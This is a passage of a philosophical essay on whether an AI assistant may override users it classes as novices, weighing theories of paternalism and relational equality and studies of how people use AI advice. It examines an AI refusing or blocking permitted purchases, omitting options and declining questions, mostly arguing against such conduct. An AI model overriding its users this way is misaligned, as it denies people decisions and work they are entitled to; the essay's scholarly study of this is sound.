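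Pedersen's *For the Greater Individual and Social Good* defends paternalism toward the young on grounds other than competence. Its first argument is that preventing an injury to a young person usually protects more years of life. Because this reasoning would give less protection to poor people, who tend to die earlier, Pedersen adds a second argument, which gives priority to people who have had less of a life so far. An AI that protected whoever stood to lose the most money would have a similar fault, because it would guard a rich novice's portfolio more closely than a cleaner's savings.

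Jansen and Wall answer the charge that their restrictions insult people partly by arguing that a rule for all volunteers singles nobody out. Turner (2023), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, likewise argues that general legislation carries less risk of stigma. That defence would not apply to a rule for novices only.

### What happens when novices use AI advice

Arneson compares leaving bad choosers alone with taking options away from them, but an AI can also advise them and let them decide. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier* (An, 2025) cites a field experiment with 5,179 customer-service agents in which AI assistance raised productivity by 14 per cent on average and by 34 per cent for the least skilled, so advice alone narrowed the gap between them and their more skilled colleagues. It also cites a study of 758 consultants in which those who relied on AI for a task beyond its abilities did worse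 than those who worked unaided, and the less skilled were more likely to make this mistake. An suggests that AI narrows gaps on routine tasks and widens them on complex ones. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but his direct evidence is informal observation of ten to twenty colleagues.

In a larger test, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), researchers showed 623 people without medical training twelve photographs each and asked whether each one showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An AI also answered for every photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that ten of its answers were right and two were wrong. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from a language model.

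On average, the AI's help raised accuracy from 69.7 to 75.8 per cent, but the effect depended on whether the AI was right:

| What participants saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanation made people follow the AI more in both cases. Those who were never right when the AI was wrong had also done worse on their own, answering 65.8 per cent correctly before any help, compared with 72.5 per cent for the rest. So the people who needed advice more were also less able to reject bad advice.

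The researchers also gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph without a list of choices. Wrong AI answers had almost no effect on the doctors' accuracy. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion. That is likely, but the doctors' first answers, given without help, were right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so bad advice could not lower their accuracy much. A better comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task and relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong.

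Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, ran a randomised study closer to ordinary use. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from self-care at home to an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would.

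When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3 per cent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2 per cent of the time, no better than the control group. Some left out important details when they described the situation to the model, and others did not use a correct suggestion it gave them.

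The models did well by themselves because a researcher had typed in everything relevant, so these figures don't show that a model should decide for a real patient. An AI that overrode a patient would know only what the patient had told it, and its decision could suffer from the same missing details. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for what is missing, but they would still need the patient's answers.

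Following an AI can also seriously hurt novices. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt for three months with sodium bromide he had bought online. He came to hospital believing his neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and stayed for three weeks. The doctors never saw his conversation, but when they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide without a specific health warning.

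This case shows a kind of harm that giving the AI the power to override users would not have prevented, though one case can't show how often it happens. The man didn't give the AI an order it could have blocked, and as far as anyone knows, he didn't reject its advice. A warning, or a question about what the bromide was for, might have stopped him.

### When a novice disagrees

An override changes the result only when the user wants something other than what the AI recommends. *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement* (Gomez, Unberath and Huang, 2023) describes earlier research in which novices were more likely to follow AI recommendations blindly. If that holds generally, overriding novices would change fewer decisions than their error rates suggest, and it would not prevent the errors they make by following wrong recommendations.

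The skin study provides the best evidence here for overriding novices. The AI was right 83.3 per cent of the time, while participants who had its advice were right 75.8 per cent of the time. Adopting the AI's answer every time would therefore have added 7.5 points to their accuracy, more than the 6.1 points they gained from the advice. There were only two possible answers, so either the participant or the AI was right whenever they disagreed, and the AI's higher accuracy means that the participant was wrong more often than not.

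However, the same reasoning would have justified overriding the doctors. With the AI's help, they ranked the right disease first about a third of the time, while the AI was right in roughly four cases out of five. A rule that overrides anyone who does worse than the AI would have taken more decisions from the experts than from the public, although the two groups are hard to compare because their tasks differed.

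The photographs also came without the background information a patient would have, which Xu and colleagues list as a limitation. A man who disagrees with an AI that calls his mole harmless may do so because he knows it began to bleed last week. Their scoring also counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm equally, though missing a melanoma is usually much worse than seeing a doctor unnecessarily. Most of the public's improvement came from recognising harmless moles, so an AI that overrode a worried patient's request for an appointment could raise its accuracy and still do harm.

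A novice's disagreement can be worth heeding even if he is a poor judge overall. Suppose an AI proposes 100 plans to the cleaner, of which 80 are good for him and 20 are bad. He objects to only four of the good plans and five of the bad ones. He has missed three quarters of the bad plans, so he would do badly on a test of his judgement. But five of the nine plans he objects to are bad, so if good and bad plans matter equally, the AI should stop whenever he objects.

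If he misjudged three plans in ten, good and bad alike, as in the off-switch example, he would catch more of the bad plans, but most of his objections would be to good ones. The value of his objections depends on how much more often he objects to bad plans than to good ones. They will be rare and valuable if he speaks up only when he knows something specific, such as that he has to leave his flat by spring, but may be worth nothing if he objects because an advertisement caught his eye. The AI can find out which kind of reason he has by asking him.

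Users may never raise these objections if the AI's explanations are persuasive. The written explanations in the skin study made people more likely to accept wrong answers, and those persuaded to give up a correct answer would no longer point out the AI's error. Gomez and colleagues tried asking for users' knowledge earlier, by letting people who did not recognise an uncommon bird describe its features before the AI identified it. This gave the AI information it could use. It also made people more willing to agree with the AI, which helps only when the AI is right.

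### What novices lose

If an AI always steps in, the cleaner may remain a novice. People learn to judge investments partly by making them, and someone whose orders the AI blocks has less reason to work out whether they were sensible. An argues that handing routine calculation to an AI can free people for harder thinking, but that handing over judgement may weaken their ability to check the AI's decisions.

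The long-run loss from not letting novices decide could be large. In the earlier example with a plan 80 per cent likely to be good, deferring to the cleaner loses 0.10 per decision compared with the AI acting alone, while deferring to someone as reliable as the actuary gains 0.10. If twenty decisions made him as good a judge as she is, the next twenty would make up for the loss. An AI that considered only the current decision would never defer to him, so he would never get that practice.

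How much novices learn from making their own decisions depends on the kind of decision. Someone who misjudges a weekly food budget finds out within days and can do better next week. Someone who invests a pension finds out decades later, and may conclude from one lucky bet on a single company that such bets are wise. Other mistakes, such as missing a melanoma, are so harmful that nobody should have to learn by making them. Learning is therefore a good reason to leave novices in charge of small, frequent and reversible decisions, but a weak reason to let them risk everything at once.

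Overriding a novice's choices can also keep the AI from detecting that she has improved. If it blocks a patient's request for an appointment, it may never get evidence that she was right to be worried, so it would keep treating her as a poor judge.

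## Does overriding novices fail to treat them as equals?

Suppose the AI has classed both users correctly, and its refusal to buy the shares leaves the cleaner richer than if it had bought them. He can still object that it treated the actuary as someone who runs her own life and him as someone who needs looking after. Philosophers who press this objection accept that he gained, but they hold that one adult can wrong another by taking over his decisions, even for his benefit.

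### Putting one's own judgement in place of another's

Seana Shiffrin argues in her 2000 essay *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* that paternalism is wrong because of the paternalist's reason for acting. A paternalist substitutes her own judgement or action for another person's, in a matter within his legitimate control, because she thinks hers is better. In a passage that Voigt quotes, Shiffrin argues that this shows too little respect for his capacity to judge, his capacity to act, or his claim to control that part of his life. The objection applies even if the paternalist is the better judge.

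*Identity Threat*, an essay that draws on Shiffrin, describes a case in which Tina steers Ursula's choice of where to study because Tina thinks she would choose better. Ursula may agree that Tina knows more about education, but she is unlikely to agree that this entitles Tina to guide a choice that mainly concerns Ursula. The cleaner could likewise admit that the AI knows more about shares and still resent it for making the decision.

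On Shiffrin's account, refusing to help someone may not be paternalistic if the reason isn't that they chose badly. Her essay defends courts that decline to enforce grossly one-sided contracts. Such a court may refuse just because it doesn't want to help the stronger party exploit the weaker one. An AI developer might likewise say that it doesn't want to help anyone make reckless bets. But it can't use that defence to refuse a novice if its AI has just bought the same shares for an expert, such as an actuary.

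Honest persuasion usually isn't paternalistic either. In *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, Cholbi (2016) explains that sincerely trying to persuade someone with reasons shows at least minimal confidence in his ability to respond to them. Cholbi also cites the philosopher George Tsai's warning that a person can give reasons in a way that leaves no room to think. If the AI sent the cleaner eleven warnings and gave him two minutes to confirm his order, he would formally keep the decision but could hardly think it through.

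### Users the AI obeys and users it manages

Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) is more about lasting relations between people than about single acts. Anderson argued that the point of equality is to end hierarchies in which some people command others or look down on them, and she rejected the view that it is mainly to compensate people for bad luck. On her view, known as relational equality, differences in wealth matter chiefly because they tend to produce such hierarchies.

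Anderson objected to compensating people for their deficiencies. She imagined the letters a State Equality Board might enclose with the cheques, including one to the stupid and untalented. The money would help them, but the stated reason for sending it would be insulting. She made a similar complaint about compulsory insurance if the government's reason is that citizens are too foolish to run their own lives.

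Arneson's case for closing bad options also depends on dividing people into good and bad choosers, and Voigt thinks this makes it especially vulnerable to a relational objection. An honest explanation of the cleaner's refusal would resemble a letter from Anderson's board, since the company would have to tell him that it bought the shares for another customer but did not think him good enough at this to have them. Few people feel insulted when a cash machine limits every customer to £300 a day, but the cleaner probably would if he learned that his limit was £100 because of his job.

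A defender of the AI can answer that it overrides the actuary too, for instance when she wants to mix cleaning products. Everyone is a novice at most things, so the AI would obey each person in some matters and override them in others, and nobody would rank above anybody else. Cholbi likewise allows that one person may think herself the better judge of another's finances but not of his diet.

This answer would be good if the AI overrode everyone about equally often, on matters of about equal importance. But people have a great deal at stake in money, health and law, and schooling helps with all three. If the AI judges expertise from education, occupation or prose style, it will tend to class the same people as novices each time. If it overrides a cleaner on money, health and law, obeying him about drains does little to make up for it.

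### Declining to grade people

People differ in how well they reason, so anyone who believes in equality has to say what people have equally. The philosopher Ian Carter bases his answer on what John Rawls called a range property. Some points inside a circle are nearer the centre than others, but all of them are equally inside it. In the same way, everyone above a certain minimum of the capacities that make someone a moral agent is equally a moral agent. In *Basic Equality Revisited*, Carter (2021) argues that although abilities vary within this range, a person's status should depend on being within it, not on the exact level of those abilities.

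Carter's *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011) describes the attitude that goes with this status as "opacity respect". Once someone is above the minimum, other people should not look behind the exterior he presents to grade his abilities. Carter concedes that people often can't help seeing differences in ability. Respect then requires them not to count what they have seen as a reason for treating him one way rather than another. Cholbi compares this to a judge's duty to set aside hearsay.

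An AI can't easily avoid noticing differences in expertise either. Fuentes and Mueller found an internal expertise score in three small models, though nobody had asked the models to produce one. To explain anything well, an AI also has to take some account of what the user knows.

The philosopher Christopher Nathan raises a similar objection to Carter, that his view would rule out many of the ordinary assessments people make of one another. Carter (2019), in *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, responds by distinguishing two versions of the view. In the first, only the state owes people opacity respect. In the second, individuals also owe it to one another, but only about the basic capacities that make someone an agent, while the state owes it about certain other capacities as well.

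Skill with shares is presumably not a basic capacity, so a friend could refuse to buy shares for the cleaner because he thinks the cleaner is hopeless with money, and still show him this kind of respect. Whether an AI company may do the same depends on whether it is more like a friend or a state. A small firm whose customers can easily leave is closer to a friend. If three companies' assistants handled most people's banking, those companies would have power over their customers closer to a state's, and perhaps a state's duty not to grade them.

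Carter (2022), in *Basic Equality and Contexts of Opacity Respect*, also argues that this "evaluative abstinence" suits only some contexts, and that these are also the contexts in which we tend to favour treating people as equals. Explaining and deciding seem to differ in this way. Most people accept that a teacher may give different pupils different explanations, but think two adults should have the same say over their own savings.

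To explain shares to the cleaner, the AI mainly needs to know what he has already learned, such as whether he knows the word "volatility", rather than how well he reasons. The AI can ask him, and if it guesses wrong, he can say that he already knows this or is lost. Its estimate of him also helps him make his own decision. If the AI instead uses the estimate to decide for him, his decision no longer counts, and he can't easily correct the estimate because the AI has already concluded that his word is unreliable.

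An explanation can also take a decision away from the user by leaving out options. The answer that left out a tapering schedule for the patient with ten days of alprazolam left was otherwise helpful. An AI might likewise omit individual shares from the cleaner's simplified list of investments on the assumption that he couldn't cope with them. A reasonable test is whether he could read the simple version and still choose anything the actuary could.

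### What makes the expert boss?

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), Estlund calls the step from "she knows what should be done" to "she has authority over the others" the "expert/boss fallacy". He is a political philosopher who writes mainly about epistocracy, or rule by the wise. A patient has good reason to follow a doctor who knows more, but Estlund thinks the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he argues that a majority bosses people as much as a panel of experts would. He thinks the question "What makes you boss?" can sometimes have a satisfactory answer, but "because I know best" is not one.

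Estlund's point should apply with more force to savings than to voting. He notes that voters help to rule other people, which weakens each person's claim to vote without interference. If superior knowledge isn't enough to justify taking away someone's vote, it is hard to see how it could justify taking over that person's own savings.

Estlund requires that a justification for ruling people be acceptable to a wide range of reasonable points of view, including some mistaken ones. He doesn't argue that everyone judges equally well, but reasonable people can dispute who the experts are. For example, someone might reasonably suspect that educated people are an unrepresentative group whose biases cancel out the benefit of their knowledge. The cleaner has a similar complaint if the AI judges his competence by signs that partly reflect class.

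*Estlund on Epistocracy* replies that this argument does not rule out every case for giving experts more say. The reply has some force in the savings case, because anyone can check how an AI's past investments performed, whereas there is no agreed way to check who is wise about justice. The cleaner could hardly dispute a long public record, but he could still dispute the AI's judgement of him, which has no such record.

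Estlund's *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019) concedes that the right against paternalism has an exception, which he calls the "competence gap proviso". Adults may govern young children partly because children judge badly and adults judge much better. Estlund suspects that the right to an equal share in political power has a similar limit, but he concludes only that defenders of democracy have to explain why rule by experts isn't justified.

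Estlund's exception applies only if the person falls below some minimum level of competence and whoever takes over can prevent sufficiently serious mistakes. Estlund doubts that anyone may interfere with a quite competent person merely because the result would be even better. These conditions would leave the actuary in charge. The off-switch calculation has no such limit, so under it an AI that errs less often than she does should override her too. Whether the cleaner would also stay in charge under Estlund's conditions depends on where the minimum lies, which Estlund leaves open, but a grown man who has managed a household for years is far more competent than a child, the standard example of someone below it.

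Estlund also describes two ways in which some people can be subject to others without having the same power over them: they may be more subject to the rules, or have less power to make them. In a democracy, a seat-belt law is paternalistic but creates neither inequality, because it applies to everyone and everyone has a vote. The rule about shares creates both. The actuary is exempt from a rule that binds the cleaner, but she isn't his boss, because she doesn't give him orders. The company's directors wrote the rule and may also be exempt from it, so his complaint is against them, not her.

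### Can a general rule avoid the insult?

Jansen and Wall defend general rules by arguing that such rules single nobody out. The limits they defend on medical trials imply, at most, that some unspecified people judge badly, and nearly everyone would agree with that. A bank could make the same argument for a limit on how much any customer may invest in one company.

Voigt doesn't find this entirely satisfactory, because such a rule gets in the way only of people who want what it forbids. A cautious saver may never notice it, but people who are stopped by it and know the reason for it will see that its makers consider their choice poor judgement. The bank's limit could therefore convey disrespect to the cleaner even though it applied to everyone.

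She is right that a general rule can still insult the people it stops, but the insult is milder when the rule really is general. The cleaner and the actuary, who made the same choice, both learn that the bank thinks badly of it. Under a rule for novices, the AI must first decide that the cleaner is a novice. The bank can't then say that it had only unspecified people in mind, and it clearly doesn't object to the choice itself, because it lets the actuary make it. A limit on accounts below £20,000 would have the same fault if the bank had chosen that figure as a stand-in for poor judgement, because customers would soon work out whom it was for even though its wording named nobody.

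### Interferences that offend more and less

The objection to paternalism can vary in strength. Cholbi thinks some interferences show much less respect than others, depending on which of three abilities they affect. A person needs all three to make choices and act on them. His example is a recovered alcoholic who deceives her adult son to keep him from drinking.

| Ability | How the mother interferes | What an AI might do to the cleaner |
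| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition: seeing something as an option worth considering | Hides alcohol and its appeal from him for years | Never mentions that he can hold single shares |
| Discrimination: choosing between the options he sees | Exaggerates the dangers of drinking | Overstates the chance that the company will fail |
| Satisfaction: carrying out what he has chosen | Conceals a friend's invitation to a bar after he has decided not to drink | Blocks a purchase that would spoil the pension plan he has chosen |

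Cholbi considers interfering with recognition the worst of the three, because it controls which choices a person can consider and shows the deepest mistrust of their judgement. Interfering with satisfaction is the mildest, because it accepts the person's goal and doubts only that they will stick to it. This ranking applies to interferences with the same purpose, other things being equal. Lying or using force adds a further wrong. Cholbi also thinks that paternalists should interfere with the least fundamental ability that achieves their purpose.

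A company might prefer to leave single shares out of the AI's suggestions because an omission causes fewer complaints than a refusal, but the omission is worse on Cholbi's ranking.

An open refusal to place a novice's order is harder to rank, because it depends on whether he understands the risk. If he wants a safe pension and misunderstands what he is buying, blocking the order affects only his ability to carry out his own plan. If he understands the risk and has chosen to gamble, Cholbi would class the refusal as interference with "discrimination", meaning his choice among aims, because it overrules the aim he chose.

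One could object that if the cleaner's judgement really is poor, mistrusting it is simply accurate. Cholbi replies that any ability to reason can go wrong, so respecting someone's reasoning only when it works well is not really respecting it. He still accepts that a large enough benefit can justify interfering, but the benefit must be larger when the ability is more fundamental. In the earlier off-switch example, overriding the cleaner gained only a tenth of what a good plan was worth. That might justify stopping a slip, but it seems too small to justify overruling what the cleaner wants from his life.

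### Can a machine show disrespect?

All these accounts describe one person's treatment of another. The AI may have no opinion of the cleaner, and he might prefer a machine's refusal to a bank clerk's because no one is looking down on him. Shiffrin's account is the hardest to apply to a machine because it depends on a motive, and it isn't clear that an AI has motives of the right kind.

Cholbi's account depends less on what the paternalist feels. He ties the wrong to the mistrust an act shows, which can be more or less than the mistrust behind it. He compares paternalism to cruelty, which people can commit by accident or through ignorance. But people who are accidentally cruel are still capable of knowing better, unlike a falling rock, which can't be cruel. The comparison therefore shows that an AI could be paternalistic without intending it only if an AI can treat people well or badly at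 all, which is still disputed.

This puzzle doesn't arise for the people behind the AI. If the company decided that its AI should override customers it classed as novices, the company has judged that it knows better than they do, and the AI carries out that judgement as a clerk would. It doesn't matter that no one at the company has heard of the cleaner, just as it didn't matter that the people who drew up literacy tests hadn't met most of the voters they excluded.

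Training can also produce the same behaviour without anyone choosing it, as may have happened when Claude declined to answer questions from invented villagers. The behaviour may then be a fault rather than a sign of disrespect, at least until the company learns of the pattern and leaves it in place. These doubts affect the relational objection least. If the AI regularly carries out one group's orders and manages the other group's affairs, the two groups have different standing, whether or not anyone intended it.

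### If the cleaner never finds out

Suppose the AI tells the cleaner it can't make this purchase for any customer, and he never learns that it made the purchase for the actuary. He doesn't feel insulted, and his self-respect is unharmed. If hurt feelings were the only problem, hiding the difference in treatment from him would solve it.

Voigt considers weighing such feelings as one more harm against the benefits of paternalism, but rejects this approach because relational equality concerns how people treat one another, apart from any effect on their well-being. An employer who threw away every application from one housing estate would wrong the applicants even if they all believed that someone better had got the job. Estlund's idea of subjection gives a similar result, because subjection depends on what others have the power to do to a person. The cleaner is subject to the rule even if he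 never gives an order that would trigger it.

Philosophers disagree about how much secrecy matters. Cholbi thinks paternalism is insulting because it intrudes on a person's agency, so the intrusion is still wrong when nobody notices it. He contrasts this with Nicolas Cornell's view that the basic wrong is the insult a paternalistic act expresses. On Cornell's view, more might depend on what the refusal conveys, and to whom. Niko Kolodny, whose work on social hierarchy Estlund discusses, thinks hierarchy matters especially among people who share a social setting and experience the attitudes that come with it. The cleaner experiences none of those attitudes, so Kolodny's concern may apply less to him.

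But the company had to lie to him to achieve this, and he may find out. If the actuary mentions her shares while he is cleaning her office, he will learn both that the AI treated him differently and that the company hid it.

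## Should authority over one's own life depend on competence at all?

If the cleaner complained, the company could point out that the law also takes decisions away from adults whom it considers incompetent. In *Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded* (1979), whose title uses the medical term of its day, the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked what could justify doing this to people with mild intellectual disabilities. Some laws limited their right to marry, sign contracts or manage money, for their own protection. His argument runs roughly like this:

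1. People with mild intellectual disabilities are worse than average at foreseeing the results of their choices, so they are more likely to harm themselves.
2. Suppose that average people may restrict them for this reason, simply because average people are abler.
3. Gifted people are abler than average people, who make harmful choices that the gifted would have avoided.
4. The gifted may then restrict average people.
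5. Average people do not accept that anyone may restrict them on this ground.
6. They must therefore either give up restricting people with disabilities or find a better reason for it than being abler.

The argument is a problem for any sliding view of authority, on which a person's say rises and falls with competence, including the view that follows from the off-switch game. On such a view, the actuary could lose authority to someone more competent. One answer is a threshold view, on which everyone above a minimum level of competence has the same authority, so a gifted person has no more than an average one. A more radical answer is that authority over one's own life doesn't depend on competence at all.

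### Having enough ability

Wikler saw how average people might defend a competence threshold. Intelligence is comparative, but competence at a task need not be, because a person can have enough ability for it and gain little from more. Someone who can use a timetable to find a bus that gets her to work on time hardly benefits from doing it twice as fast. If most of ordinary life is like this, average and gifted people are equally competent to run their own lives, while someone who can't manage its tasks falls below the threshold.

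How much ability a person needs depends on how hard the tasks are, which society partly controls. Simpler contracts would let more people handle their own money, but would somewhat disadvantage those who benefit from complicated ones. Wikler therefore considered where to set the threshold partly a question of justice.

Wikler returned to the subject in a 2009 chapter, *Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement*, whose subtitle asks whether civil liberties presuppose roughly equal mental ability. Hanson (2009), in *Future Incompetence*, quotes a passage about people with mild or moderate disabilities who don't seem dull to themselves on certain farms but do after moving to the city. The abler majority has arranged the city to suit itself, so people who could manage on the farm now need supervision. Wikler then asks whether people with enhanced intelligence would be within their rights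 to take away everyone else's rights, presumably for humane reasons, and answers yes. Hanson treats this as a test for paternalists, who should ask whether they would accept the same treatment.

*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) disagrees with Wikler. It argues that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict incompetent people for their own good, but does not let enhanced people restrict normal people. This is a good answer to anyone who claims a right to rule just because they are cleverer, but it may not answer the story of the farm and the city. If enhanced people rebuilt the world so that normal people could no longer cope with it, normal people would fall below the minimum for competence, and the same principle might then let enhanced people restrict them.

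### An AI abler than both users

An AI could soon be a better judge than the actuary, much as gifted people are better judges than average people. Suppose that, when asked 100 times whether a very complicated investment suits a particular saver, the cleaner is wrong 42 times, the actuary 38 times and the AI twice. The actuary makes only four fewer mistakes than the cleaner, while the AI makes 36 fewer than the actuary. If being the better judge were enough to justify overriding someone, the case for letting the AI override the actuary would be almost as strong as the case for letting it override the cleaner.

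With these figures, the AI in the off-switch calculation would treat the two users differently only while between 38 and 42 per cent of its plans were bad. The actuary might support a sliding view because it puts her above the cleaner, but as the AI improved, she would probably lose her authority soon after he lost his.

A competence threshold protects both novices and experts, provided that it doesn't depend on the AI's ability. Estlund allows someone to take over a person's decisions only if the person falls below a minimum level of competence and the one taking over would do much better. A very able AI would meet the second condition for almost anyone, so only the first would still protect people.

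AI could also make the minimum harder to reach, as the city did. If most savers let AIs choose for them, banks might design products that only an AI can compare, and within a few years even an actuary might be unable to choose a pension unaided. If a company then overrode her because she couldn't cope, it would be relying on incompetence its own industry had created. But AI can also make hard tasks easier, for example by putting a long contract into plain words, and a company that could do this and didn't would have little excuse for calling its customers incompetent.

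### Where to draw the line

Glod, in *Soft Paternalism*, distinguishes a fixed threshold from a relational standard based on percentiles. Under a relational standard, a bank that overrode the least competent tenth of its customers would always have somebody to override, however well they all learned to invest. Everyone could pass a fixed threshold, but it may still be arbitrary, since a person just below the line differs very little from one just above it. Glod thinks this arbitrariness is easier to accept with an age limit than with a test of intelligence, because age is easy to establish, while people disagree about what intelligence is and how it bears on decisions. He also warns that agencies and firms that profit from supervising people would press for a higher minimum. A bank that charges more for managed accounts than for simple purchases would have that incentive.

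The minimum competence required can vary with the subject. *Competence, paternalism, and public policy for mentally retarded people* criticises the legal tradition of treating competence as all or nothing, and supports limited guardianship, under which a person loses authority only over the matters he can't handle. This is better for someone who can run a household but not an estate, but it creates a risk for novices. If the minimum for investing were a good knowledge of investments, most adults would fail it, and the threshold view would still give experts more authority than novices.

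To avoid this, a threshold has to measure whether a person can decide once someone has explained the matter, rather than what he already knows. *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* (den Hartogh, 2015) lists the abilities that most writers agree on. A competent person can tell the options apart, understand their main consequences, take rough account of how likely these are, judge them by his own values, and choose accordingly. The cleaner can do all of this, even if he doesn't yet know that a share can fall below the price he paid for it.

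### When riskier decisions demand more competence

Many doctors and ethicists require more competence for riskier decisions. *Deciding for Others* (Buchanan and Brock, 1986), which deals with decisions for elderly people who can't make their own, gives the best-known defence of this standard. Someone who assesses a patient can mistakenly leave her to suffer from a choice she wasn't able to make, or mistakenly take away a choice she was able to make. The first mistake is worse when the choice is dangerous, so Buchanan and Brock require better understanding and reasoning as the likely harm grows. A patient who may decide about a mild painkiller may therefore not be competent to refuse a treatment that would save her life.

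*Capacity and the competent patient*, a set of Stanford University course notes, summarizes five reasons others have given for this standard: it matches how people judge competence in the rest of life, suits the practice of informed consent, fits the law, confines a finding of incompetence to one decision, and balances a person's well-being against her right to decide. The notes also report the view that the assessor should look at how the patient reasons, not at what she chooses.

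Buchanan and Brock call competence a threshold concept, since a person either may or may not make a given decision. But because the threshold rises with risk, their standard can work like a sliding scale across many decisions. Suppose the cleaner scores 60 out of 100 for financial reasoning and the actuary 80. If choosing a savings account requires a score of 20, a broad fund 50 and a single company's shares 70, both may choose the account or the fund, but only the actuary may choose the shares. Her greater ability gives her authority over more of her own life. If no decision required more than 55, the two would have equal authority. So it matters to the cleaner whether the requirements stop rising at a level that ordinary adults can reach. They might well do so in a hospital checking for the effects of dementia, but an AI that grades expertise has no obvious stopping point.

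### Risk by the person's own values

Roberts (2017), in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, also demands more competence for riskier decisions, but measures risk by what the person cares about. Roberts requires the capacities to acquire knowledge, to choose means that suit one's ends, and to form and revise a life plan. A life plan here is a rough ordering of a person's values, often unstated, that includes how much of one thing they would risk for another.

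In one of Roberts's cases, a magician asks a surgeon to amputate his hand. The magician works as a barista but still dreams of performing full time, and he dislikes accepting help even with his taxes. Losing a hand would damage most of what he values, so the clinicians set a high standard of competence, which he fails to meet. Sandra wants a surgeon to amputate her leg. She has wanted this for a long time, has tried getting about the house on crutches and in a wheelchair, and accepts the inconvenience. The operation isn't very risky by her values, so she has to meet only a low standard, which the magician could also have met, and the surgeon goes ahead.

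This version could reverse the ranking of the two savers. If the cleaner has no dependants and would rather lose everything than never have tried for a house, putting his savings into one company may fit his plans well. The same investment is much riskier for the actuary if she needs her savings to pay for her husband's care, so she would have to show more competence than the cleaner would.

Roberts considers the objection that people should be free to act against their own values. He answers that autonomy is more than being left alone, and that a stricter test based on a person's own values helps him live by them. This is less convincing when the values are changing. If the cleaner has told the AI for ten years that he wants a safe pension and now wants to gamble on a house, the AI will treat the order as risky because it conflicts with his old plan. He would face the stricter test just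 when he was using his capacity to revise a plan, one of the three capacities Roberts wants to protect. Roberts could reply that a man who can explain why he changed his mind will pass. That seems right, but he would still have to justify the change to the AI.

Roberts limits the use of competence tests more strictly than most. Roberts argues that a person who has shown competence gains a right against further checks and delays as well as against refusal, because repeated delays can ruin a plan that depends on timing. On this view, an AI that had once established that the cleaner understood the risk of a single share could not question him again at every similar purchase.

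### Competent to agree but not to refuse

Refusing a life-saving operation is much riskier than agreeing to it, so on Buchanan and Brock's standard the same patient may be competent to agree but not to refuse. Mark Wicclair, whose objection den Hartogh discusses, finds this unacceptable because an ability to choose should not depend on which option someone chooses. *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* (Culver and Gert, 1990) likewise ties competence to a kind of decision, which is the same whether the patient accepts or refuses. A patient who may only agree has no authority in the sense used here, since the doctors' recommendation will prevail whatever she says.

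The asymmetry would matter even more with an AI. The Stanford notes say that a doctor's greater knowledge is a reason to demand more competence for refusing treatment than for accepting it. An AI that knew far more than any of its users could use the same reason to let all of them agree with it but very few disagree, and the actuary would have no special protection.

*Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, a systematic review, collects the defenders' replies. Some defenders, including Buchanan and Brock, admit that the result is odd but accept it. Others say that consenting and refusing are separate decisions, which can demand different levels of competence. A more modest reply is that a dangerous refusal gives doctors a reason to check whether the patient is competent. The same reasoning could justify an AI asking the cleaner a question when he gives an alarming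 order, but not judging him incompetent because of the order itself.

Den Hartogh agrees that the competence required depends on risk, but he rejects the asymmetry between accepting and refusing. He argues that the risk belongs to the whole choice, because one of the patient's options is dangerous. If she isn't competent to refuse the operation, she isn't competent to accept it either, so even if she later changes her mind and agrees, the doctors still need consent from her representative. On this view, if the company's AI judged that the cleaner was not competent to reject a bond fund, his clicking "accept" would not authorise the purchase. The company could no longer rely on the agreement of customers whose disagreement it would have ignored.

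Some people may also be able to refuse an option competently even though they can't compare all the options. In *Ditching decision making capacity*, Schwan cites an argument by Navin and colleagues that the usual account of capacity leaves out some patients who should have authority to refuse. A patient might be unable to compare three treatments but quite certain that she will not live with a feeding tube. Similarly, a saver who couldn't rank ten funds might know that he can't have his money locked away for five years.

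### A test of ability or a judgement about the outcome

Suppose two patients understand their situation equally well and one of them chooses the more dangerous option. If doctors raise the standard of competence for that patient, they do so because of what they think might happen to him, since his abilities are the same. Schöne-Seifert (2017), in *Patients' Decision-Making Competence*, calls this hidden paternalism. She also warns that if doctors lower the standard for safe treatments, they may describe a severely disturbed patient's agreement as autonomous when it isn't. She would use a fixed threshold instead.

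Den Hartogh, who accepts that risk should count, agrees that the variable standard disguises its role. Supporters of the standard can promise never to override a competent person, but the promise means little if every good reason for overriding him has already counted against his competence. The review lists ten works that reply that no assessment of capacity can be free of value judgements. This is true, since somebody has to decide how much understanding is enough, but it is a reason to state the judgement openly. Den Hartogh would do that by dropping the verdict "competent" and weighing a person's abilities against the possible harm, how much the choice matters to that person and how severe the interference would be.

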